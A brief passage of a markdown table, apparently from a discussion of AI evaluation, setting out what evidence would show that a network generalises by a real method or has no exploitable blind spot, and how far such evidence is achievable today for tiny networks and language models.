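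| Succeeds by a general method | Success under changed rules and at greater lengths, plus interventions showing the same mechanism at work throughout | Yes for a firm answer, though tests alone can make it likely | Nearly, for a few tiny networks; only in part, and on narrow tasks, for language models |
| Has no blind spot an opponent could find | A proof covering everything an opponent could enter; determined searches that find nothing are weaker evidence | Yes, unless testers can try every input | No, for any open-ended task |
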